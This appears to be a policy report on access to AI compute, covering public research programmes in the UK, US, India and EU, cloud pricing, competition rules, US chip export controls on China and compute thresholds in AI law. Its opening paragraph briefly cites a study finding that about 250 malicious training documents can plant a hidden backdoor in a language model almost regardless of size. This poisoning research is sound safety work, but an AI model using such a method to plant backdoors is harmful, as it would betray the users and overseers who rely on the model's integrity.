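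Almost anything free attracts more applicants than it can serve, so the work done on Isambard-AI is better evidence of the need for public compute than the demand for its free time. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model, almost regardless of the model's size. Anthropic has plenty of chips, so that study might have happened anyway. A clearer case is UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, which has used more than half a million GPU-hours to build models for Welsh, Cornish and other languages that large developers have little commercial reason to prioritise.

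But chips are not always the main obstacle. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) listed the barriers that researchers had reported in an early consultation. Most involved finding, cleaning, storing and moving data.

### Will the market serve them?

Cloud contracts suit companies with steady demand, because clouds give their best discounts to customers who commit for one or three years. Sochat and Milroy (2025) point out in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* that a scientist may need a large cluster only a few times a month and pays for it from a grant that soon runs out. In one performance study, a cloud could not supply all the servers the researchers had requested, and they paid $4,000 while waiting for the rest, which never arrived.

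Researchers who plan ahead can rent cloud GPUs for less. Sochat and Milroy found that an Amazon server with eight H100s cost $55 to $92 an hour on demand, but $31.46 if the customer reserved a block of time. That is just under $4 per GPU-hour, with no multi-year commitment.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that governments shouldn't subsidise something that gets cheaper by itself, and would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability does fall over the years, but H100 rents rose by more than a third in the five months to March 2026, so a fixed grant bought less computing. A doctoral student also can't wait several years for prices to fall.

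### Can a government get chips?

The UK bought its own. McIntosh-Smith puts the price of each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips at about £25,000, or £136 million in total.

Public buyers draw on the same limited supply of chips as everyone else. Isambard-AI in Bristol has a tiny effect on other buyers, because it has less than 0.03 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. A government that wanted a frontier cluster would compete much more directly with AI developers for chips and power. Even the size of Isambard-AI's successor depends partly on power supply, according to the University of Bristol.

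The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly uses chips that others already own. It combines time on federally funded supercomputers with donations from more than 25 companies and non-profit organisations. Voltage Park, a neocloud, says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is giving one million H100-hours, equal to 114 chips running for a year. Donations cost the government little, but donors give up more income when chip rental prices are high.

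India subsidises GPU rentals from private companies. An answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, put the average price at ₹115 per GPU-hour, of which the government would pay up to 40 per cent. With the full subsidy, the user would pay about ₹69, close to the ₹65 (about 70 US cents) that the government now advertises.

This method exposes the programme to world prices. At the Indian average of ₹115 an hour, a provider earns about $1.30, while H100s rented for $2.74 in October 2026. The Indian average includes cheaper chips, but the gap is still large. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that month that companies chosen for the programme would probably sell computing power abroad. India loses little if they do so because Indian users don't want the chips, but if foreign customers pay more, it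 will have to raise its subsidy to keep the providers.

### Choosing who gets the time

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, allocates time on Isambard-AI and a second machine in Cambridge through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The simplest route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep fewer than five GPUs running constantly. Staff sort applications into three tiers after a light review. If they can't supply everyone in a tier, they choose partly at random, and in the top tier they favour people who haven't used AIRR before.

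Choosing partly at random will sometimes mean rejecting the better project, but it lets UKRI aim to give successful applicants access within a month. NAIRR sends each proposal to at least two reviewers. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) says that applicants get a decision within three months and then wait one to three weeks to start. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good project may get only part of the computing time requested if the chosen machine is too busy. Half the requested time is still useful for a series of experiments but may be of little use for one long training run.

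UK subsidy rules also limit what AIRR can give to companies. In a research project, free compute can cover at most 70 per cent of a small company's eligible costs and 50 per cent of a large one's. A startup with no money of its own therefore can't use the programme.

Indian experts disagree about who should get priority for the chips. *India's AI compute race*, by Akshita Singh, quotes Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, who fears that a first-come, first-served system would reward institutions with practice at writing proposals. He would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few recipients, which suits a programme that aims to train a large model better than one that supports research.

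### Four programmes compared

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and is free to users, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR's first machines had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. CSET seems to have used the rating of a slower version of the H100, and at the usual dense rate the total was about 3,800.

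One old supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5 per cent of that and was due to close in October 2024. The other machines had the combined speed of fewer than 500 H100s, although partners have since added more. By April 2025, NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Antypas also reported that 80 per cent of the partners' resources were in use, but this measures how many resources had users, not how busy the chips were. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre with $35 million over five years. The award pays for coordination and support, so it won't add many chips.

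The UK's Isambard-AI has about 5,448 H100-equivalents, since each of its chips contains a GPU with the H100's rated speed. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Isambard-AI and Dawn, the Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025. AIRR replaced Dawn with Zenith in October. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the government's money would increase Cambridge's computing power sixfold. If each of Dawn's Intel chips counts as roughly one H100, Zenith has about 6,000 H100-equivalents.

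India's numbers are larger but less certain. The government advertises more than 38,000 GPUs, but by June 2025 providers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 it had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported in February that just over 300 users had 15,114 GPUs in use, or 38 per cent of those on offer. A month later, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share at a fifth and attributed this to slow deployment and allocation, and to users' lack of money.

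The two estimates may count different things, such as chips assigned to users and chips running jobs. Both could also overstate the waste if providers install chips only when someone requests them. If the number installed had stayed at 17,300, the 15,114 in use would be 87 per cent of them. Either way, a large total on a government website doesn't help a user who waits months for approval.

The EU provides public compute through "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with technical help and give startups and small companies free time. It had selected 19 of them by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI and also serves other sciences. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the planned number of gigafactories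 to as many as five.

The last column below shows how long each programme would take to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates as of September 2025. This assumes that all of a programme's chips could run as one cluster at 40 per cent MFU.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Price to users | Who qualifies | Demand and use | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
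| NAIRR (US) | About 3,800 in 2024, mostly since retired | Free | US-based researchers and teachers | 350 projects approved from over 600 requests by April 2025 | 10 years |
| AIRR (UK) | 5,448 in Bristol, perhaps 6,000 in Cambridge | Free, but companies share project costs | UK researchers, companies and other organisations | Every Isambard-AI round oversubscribed | 3–4 years |
| IndiaAI | At most about 38,000 if none is faster than an H100 | About ₹65 an hour | Researchers, students, startups, small companies, public bodies | 20–38% of offered chips in use in early 2026 | At least a year |
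| AI factories (EU) | About 24,000 in JUPITER alone | Free for startups and small companies | Researchers, companies, public bodies | JUPITER shared with other sciences | Almost 2 years on JUPITER |

### What the programmes are big enough for

Academic research and safety testing fit within all four. A University of Manchester team took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, to adapt a weather model to predict British air pollution. Another project used 50,000 GPU-hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models. Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch on text that showed AI behaving well or badly. Replacing 0.1 per cent of the training data with positive examples strongly affected how the models behaved. Such an experiment needs control over the whole of training, so a university can't do it by renting access to a finished model.

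The programmes can also support companies that adapt existing models. Kanishk Agrawal of the IT company Judge Group India told Singh that his firm uses GPUs mainly to adapt and run models, because training a large one from scratch is impractical. These users need chips quickly and at predictable times, so India's slow allocation is a bigger problem for them than the number of chips.

None of the programmes can train a national frontier model with the machines it has. At 40 per cent MFU, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 351 million H100-hours, while Isambard-AI supplies 48 million hours a year with every chip running constantly. Its largest open award is 1.4 million hours, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. That is enough for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/250 of the run. India has more chips, but 14 companies supply them, and an average provider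 with 2,700 H100s would need more than 14 years to complete the run.

One project at Bristol seems to contradict this. The startup Prima Mente reportedly used an award of one million GPU-hours to train a medical model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, training it would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 34 million GPU-hours at 40 per cent MFU. Either the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token or one of the figures is wrong.

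Expansion won't close the gap soon. The UK plans to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030, which would bring it to about 130,000 H100-equivalents if the baseline is Isambard-AI and Dawn. That is still slightly too few to complete the 2025 run in 100 days, and thousands of researchers would have to stop work while the run occupied the whole system.

An EU gigafactory could finish the run in about two months using 100,000 chips, if each is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The run projected for September 2026 would take eight to eleven months on the same chips, and the largest runs will probably be bigger still by the time a gigafactory opens. The EU would also have to give one developer nearly the whole machine for the length of the run, which is hard to reconcile with broad access.

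### Private pools and resale

Some venture-capital firms now reserve clusters and rent the capacity to startups they have funded, or guarantee the startups' compute contracts. Y Combinator launched a shared cluster in July 2026, after one of its startups needed 120 GPUs for two months, or about 175,000 GPU-hours, and could not find them. The UK has offered small developers a similar amount, 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours per project, but UKRI limited that round to 2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for only 13 projects at the maximum.

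A pool turns one long contract into many short ones. Suppose an investor reserves 120 GPUs for three years at $2.74 an hour each, or $8.6 million in total, and offers them to startups in 18 two-month periods. If startups fill all 18, the investor can charge them the same rate it pays. If they fill only 12, it has to charge $4.11 an hour or take a loss.

Radical Ventures, another investment firm, acts more like a broker. Hindustan Times describes a team led by David Katz that tracks available GPUs and contract terms and introduces startups to providers. Katz says the team has negotiated billions of dollars in deals over five years. He also tells providers about startups that Radical is still considering, so that chips will be available if it invests. This helps companies that investors already like, but not university labs or unfunded founders.

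Marketplaces are open to more customers. San Francisco Compute rents out data centre capacity to companies ranging from NVIDIA to small startups. Its staff search far beyond the large clouds, and one promising site turned out to be servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. The company inspects data centres because some providers are insecure or unreliable.

Startups that overestimated demand for their products also resell capacity they don't need. Suppose a company pays $2.35 an hour for chips it can't use for four months. If it sublets them at $2, it recovers 85 per cent of the cost, and someone else gets a short contract that the original provider would not have offered. Resale brings idle chips into use, whereas public purchases and investors' pools mostly change who holds the chips. But it works worst during a shortage, when owners hold on to their spare chips.

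### Competition policy

If cloud companies are using their control of compute to favour AI developers they have invested in, competition authorities could improve access without buying any chips. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff found that the developers had agreed to spend a large share of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also got rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, to exclusivity or consultation on decisions.

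FTC staff warned in their report that such deals could leave other developers with less access to compute and make it harder for the partners to change clouds. They also worried that cloud companies would learn sensitive information about AI developers that compete with them. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether it could treat such partnerships as mergers. It decided it had no power to review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic or Microsoft's with the French developer Mistral. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. In a separate CMA investigation, investigators found in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. They recommended that the CMA consider special rules for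 Amazon and Microsoft, partly because customers find it expensive and technically difficult to switch providers.

The partnerships have since become less exclusive, probably more because of the chip shortage than because of regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic needed more chips than their original partners could supply, so each now rents from several companies and can spend billions with each new supplier. Easier switching would help a smaller customer only if another cloud had spare chips and would rent them for a few months at a time.

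## Export controls and conditions on the sale of scarce chips

Export controls keep chips from customers who could pay for them. If TSMC and its rivals built enough factories, the shortage in the rental market would end, but a Chinese company would still need a US licence to buy the best American chips.

Chip prices in China reflect both the worldwide shortage and US export controls. According to IT之家, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that a system with NVIDIA's B300 chips had cost 18.5 million yuan ($2.8 million) in China the month before, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The worldwide shortage had already raised the price elsewhere. Most of the $2.2 million difference comes from the US ban on selling the B300 to China, which leaves Chinese buyers competing for the few systems that smugglers bring in.

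### What the US rules measure

The US Commerce Department has changed its tests several times:

| Date | Rule | What the department measured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips for China | A chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | Arithmetic speed, in total and per unit of chip area |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM | Memory speed per unit of area |
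| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Total computing power sent to each country |
| April 2025 | Licences for NVIDIA's H20 | Memory speed and link speed |
| January 2026 | Terms for H200 sales | Arithmetic speed, memory speed and the volume of US sales |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Total arithmetic speed that a data centre offers to Chinese companies |

NVIDIA designed new chips to fit the limits. After the 2022 rule, it sold Chinese companies the H800, which had slower links between chips than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. The department then replaced its limit on link speed with one on "performance density", the arithmetic speed per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had much slower arithmetic but fast memory, so it was better suited to generating text than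 to training.

The department measures a chip's arithmetic speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's dense speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The US and China then took turns blocking sales. NVIDIA took a $5.5 billion charge when the US began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, according to RTTNews (*Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). The US allowed sales again that summer, but by August Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying the chip, according to Fortune (2025).

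The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licences worldwide and limited how many chips some data centre operators could install in each country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

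### Selling to China during a shortage

In December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B300 doesn't, because its bandwidth is 8,000.

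Several conditions tie exports to American supply. The exporter must certify that a sale to China won't delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times. It must also certify that the sale won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users. Its total exports of the chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the US since the chip's launch.

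Under a strict reading, the condition on delays could have blocked every sale in 2026, because NVIDIA's customers were already waiting months for chips and TSMC was converting the kind of equipment used for the H200 to make newer designs. But the condition allows for normal delivery times, and a one-year wait is normal if every customer waits a year. The condition also protects only companies that order from the exporter, so it doesn't cover a startup that can't rent chips from a cloud company.

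The cap on volume is looser still. It covers all shipments since launch, so sales from earlier years count even if no American customer can get an H200 today. Chips sitting unpowered in an American warehouse probably count too. The cap is given in units in the department's introduction to the rule and in TPP in the legal text, but the limit is the same for identical chips.

The US approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. If all ten had bought the maximum, NVIDIA would have needed to ship at least 1.5 million H200s to US customers to stay within the cap.

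These conditions become easier to meet as chips become more plentiful. In a glut, no American order would be waiting and TSMC would have spare capacity. The conditions are therefore better suited to giving American buyers priority than to setting a fixed limit on China's computing power.

Congress has considered putting this priority into law. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its 2025 defence bill, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Congress left it out of the final law that December. The H200 rule gives American buyers a weaker form of priority, and the department can change it without a vote. Other bills were before the Senate in November 2026, including one that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China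 from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

Beijing limited H200 sales more than the American conditions did. The chips had to pass through the US for testing and the collection of a 25 per cent duty, which made Chinese officials worry that they might contain hidden vulnerabilities. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China, Raising Questions Over*. On 17 November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

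The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. At about $300,000 for a server with eight H200s, the approximate price in China a year earlier, those sales would amount to only 64,000 chips. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the count is too high. If the count is right, the stored chips equal more than half of all the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The chips sat in storage while H200 rental prices rose sharply.

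### Can China make enough chips of its own?

Supporters of denying chips to China argue that it can't make enough good substitutes and that its developers need more chips to train better models. They add that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad don't make up the shortfall, and that the resulting delay is worth the drawbacks.

China's own production is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. That was nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share of* (2026). That share is weak evidence of the chips' quality, because Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

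Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts China's 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million chips, including 1.6 million from Huawei and about 1 million made overseas, and demand at far above 5 million. If the world's stock of AI compute triples again in 2026, it will grow by about 40 million H100-equivalents. Even if all 3.5 million chips were as fast as an H100, they would be only 9 per cent of that growth.

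Chinese chipmakers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from foreign companies. The December 2024 limits on HBM were part of a package meant to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It is unclear how much of China's chip shortfall comes from a lack of memory.

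Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and that their share had been falling. OpenAI alone was using more compute than that. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

By then Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as China's largest source of AI compute, but only when compute is measured by rated speed. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so a Huawei chip may do less useful work than its rating suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's Ascend 910C is better in most respects than the NVIDIA cards that Chinese companies can legally buy, yet they still want the NVIDIA cards, partly because of CUDA.

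So far, China can't replace the chips it is denied. This could change within a few years if its chipmakers keep doubling their output and get enough memory.

### How far Chinese developers can manage with fewer chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Other developers' purchases suggest that they too are short of chips rather than money. Chinese companies bought more than 1 million NVIDIA gaming and workstation cards in 2026. They have also ordered over 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a new workstation card, although NVIDIA may be able to make only 3 million in 2027.

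Like other orders placed during the shortage, these probably exceed what the companies need. The cards are also a poor substitute for training chips because they lack NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs and their memory is less than a fifth as fast as the B300's.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. By the rule of thumb for training compute, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, because it is a sparse model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek used about 33 per cent of its chips' peak 16-bit throughput, close to Meta's 35 per cent. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from V3 needing less computation, but matching Meta's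 utilisation with the H800's slower links between chips also took skill.

These methods don't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so a developer with ten times as many chips can use them too. Even a more efficient model needs many chips to serve millions of people.

Reports of idle data centres in China seem to contradict claims of a shortage there. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Investors and local governments with little experience of AI had built many of the centres. Some had a mix of chip types or lacked the networks that large training runs need, and others were too far from cities to serve users quickly.

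Later prices support this explanation. A server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in China in October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. If the idle chips had been good substitutes, buyers would not have paid so much.

American companies also leave many chips idle, so chip counts can overstate or understate the US lead. But the five US hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together, a gap too large for differences in utilisation to explain. Even if Chinese companies got twice as much useful work from each chip, the hyperscalers would still have seven times their effective capacity.

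### Smuggling

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. Reports from 2025 point to at least tens of thousands more. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap with the hyperscalers.

Prosecutions suggest smuggling on a similar scale. In 2026 US prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of NVIDIA servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). At $300,000 to $600,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would be 33,000 to 67,000 chips. These could add several per cent to what China officially owned, but the charges are unproven, and other shipments have probably gone undetected.

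The high price of the B300 in China is good evidence that smugglers can't meet demand. It also gives them a strong incentive to smuggle more, since a single system can sell there for $2.2 million more than it costs elsewhere. NVIDIA has responded by vetting its customers in Asia, which cut the number of approved buyers by more than half. As a result, more Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

### Renting chips abroad

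Renting chips abroad has weakened the case for denying them to Chinese companies more than smuggling has. Reuters (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in the region. If those are B300s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, the deal covers more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. With a suitable network, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, in under 75 days.

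For years it was unclear whether such leases broke US rules. The October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but did not state whether this included renting out the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department had also advised that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user.

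The department closed much of this gap in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other places under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent MFU, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 1/200 of the compute used in the largest 2025 training run.

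The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could therefore rent small numbers of chips at many separate sites to serve users, but it couldn't join them into one large training cluster without a licence. Inference counts towards the limit too. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use.

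Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Exporters must also find out who uses a foreign data centre. If its operator won't provide enough information, the department will presume the exporter knew of any prohibited use.

A court could still narrow the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that current law gives the department power over all the services it now restricts. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, which suggests it thought it needed the extension. The House of Representatives had passed the bill when the rule came out, but the Senate had not.

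According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the department also claims that part of the restriction is not new, because the 2023 rule already applied if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

NVIDIA reportedly told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers, which would keep Chinese use just below half. No public evidence shows that NVIDIA chose the figure for this reason, and the company neither confirmed nor denied the report.

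For large sites, the November rule is much stricter than NVIDIA's limit. If NVIDIA applied its limit site by site, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. Under the November rule, it would need a licence to rent those companies more than about 750. NVIDIA's limit would be stricter only at sites with fewer than about 1,500 H100s.

It is not yet clear how many licences the department will grant. If it refuses most applications, Chinese developers will lose their best source of large clusters, and other customers will have more chips to rent. According to SemiAnalysis, capacity freed in this way had already helped lower rental prices that November.

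### What the delay is worth

If a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leading developer's compute and both increase their compute four- to fivefold a year, the Chinese developer will reach any given amount of training compute 17 to 20 months after the leader. The delay in capability is probably shorter, because matching a capability is easier than developing it first.

How much a government should give up for such a delay depends partly on how it uses the time. A year and a half could matter a great deal for military uses or for preparing safety measures, but it matters much less if the government does nothing with it.

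The cost of export controls to American companies depends on whether chips are scarce, because in a glut the chips they can't export might go unsold. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA's Colette Kress answered that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

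Denying China chips also gives its companies a reason to improve their own. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). His argument has weakened since then, because Beijing held back large imports even after Washington allowed them. The US therefore could not have kept China dependent on NVIDIA just by offering to sell more.

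The evidence supports the claim that denying chips to Chinese developers has kept them short of compute. It is much less clear how much this has delayed their models, because the largest companies could rent advanced chips abroad until late 2026.

### Chips in return for safety oversight

Governments could also use their control over chips to make developers accept safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. For example, the company would have to notify the government before a very large training run, and a later requirement would have it assess the run's risks beforehand. Auditors could check for secret runs by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run.

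Belfield would extend this arrangement to countries. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. The plan is based on nuclear energy, where countries accept inspections. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them across many scattered sites.

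Offering developers faster delivery gives a government leverage during a shortage, but almost none once anyone can buy chips immediately. If the law forbids large purchases without a licence, developers still need the licence when chips are plentiful. Belfield's proposal therefore depends more on legal control of a few suppliers than on a chip shortage.

A glut would still make the law harder to enforce. A chipmaker with unsold stock has more reason to lobby for exemptions or ignore a suspicious customer, and unwanted second-hand chips would be cheap. Developers might also have stockpiled enough chips to manage without new ones for a while, though they would fall behind within a year or two.

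The leverage over China depends mainly on how many good chips it can get by other means. The B300's price in China suggests that legal access would be worth up to $2.2 million per system to a Chinese buyer. A chip glut elsewhere would not remove that premium if the controls held, but a large increase in Huawei's output could.

The H200 sales were a partial test of conditional access, although the conditions concerned security, not AI safety. For example, a Chinese cloud company that bought the chips needed US approval to share models trained on them with users it had not disclosed. Beijing held back most of the imports even as H200 prices in China tripled. A government may refuse terms that its companies would accept, however scarce chips are.

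China might find it easier to accept terms set by an international agency than terms set by a rival. But any country that accepts inspections in return for chips has to trust that the supply will continue, and the United States changed its terms for China four times between April 2025 and November 2026.

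## Counting chips and training compute for regulation

A government that wants to attach safety duties to large training runs needs something it can measure, such as the number of chips a company owns, the rated speed of a cluster, the hours chips spend on a job, or the FLOP used to train a model.

Suppose a developer owns 40,000 H100s, keeps 10,000 of them in storage and trains a model on the other 30,000 for 100 days at 40 per cent MFU:

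| What a rule can count | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 40,000 H100s | Whether the chips are running |
| Rated speed of the cluster | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | How long and how well the developer uses it |
| Chip-hours | 72 million | How much work a chip does in an hour |
| FLOP used | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | What the finished model can do |

At 11 per cent MFU, the first three figures would be the same, but the last would drop to 2.8 × 10²⁵. Of the four figures, FLOP used is the best guide to a model's abilities, but outsiders can't observe it directly.

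### The limits in law

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply the same requirements to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

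The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, along with the main training run. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit, to write 5 trillion tokens of such text.

Providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10²² for this lower threshold and raised it after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality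 and capabilities".

California set its limit ten times higher than the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the EU's limit but not California's. California's law applies as soon as a developer starts a training run intended to exceed the limit. Every such developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

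The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two limits but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

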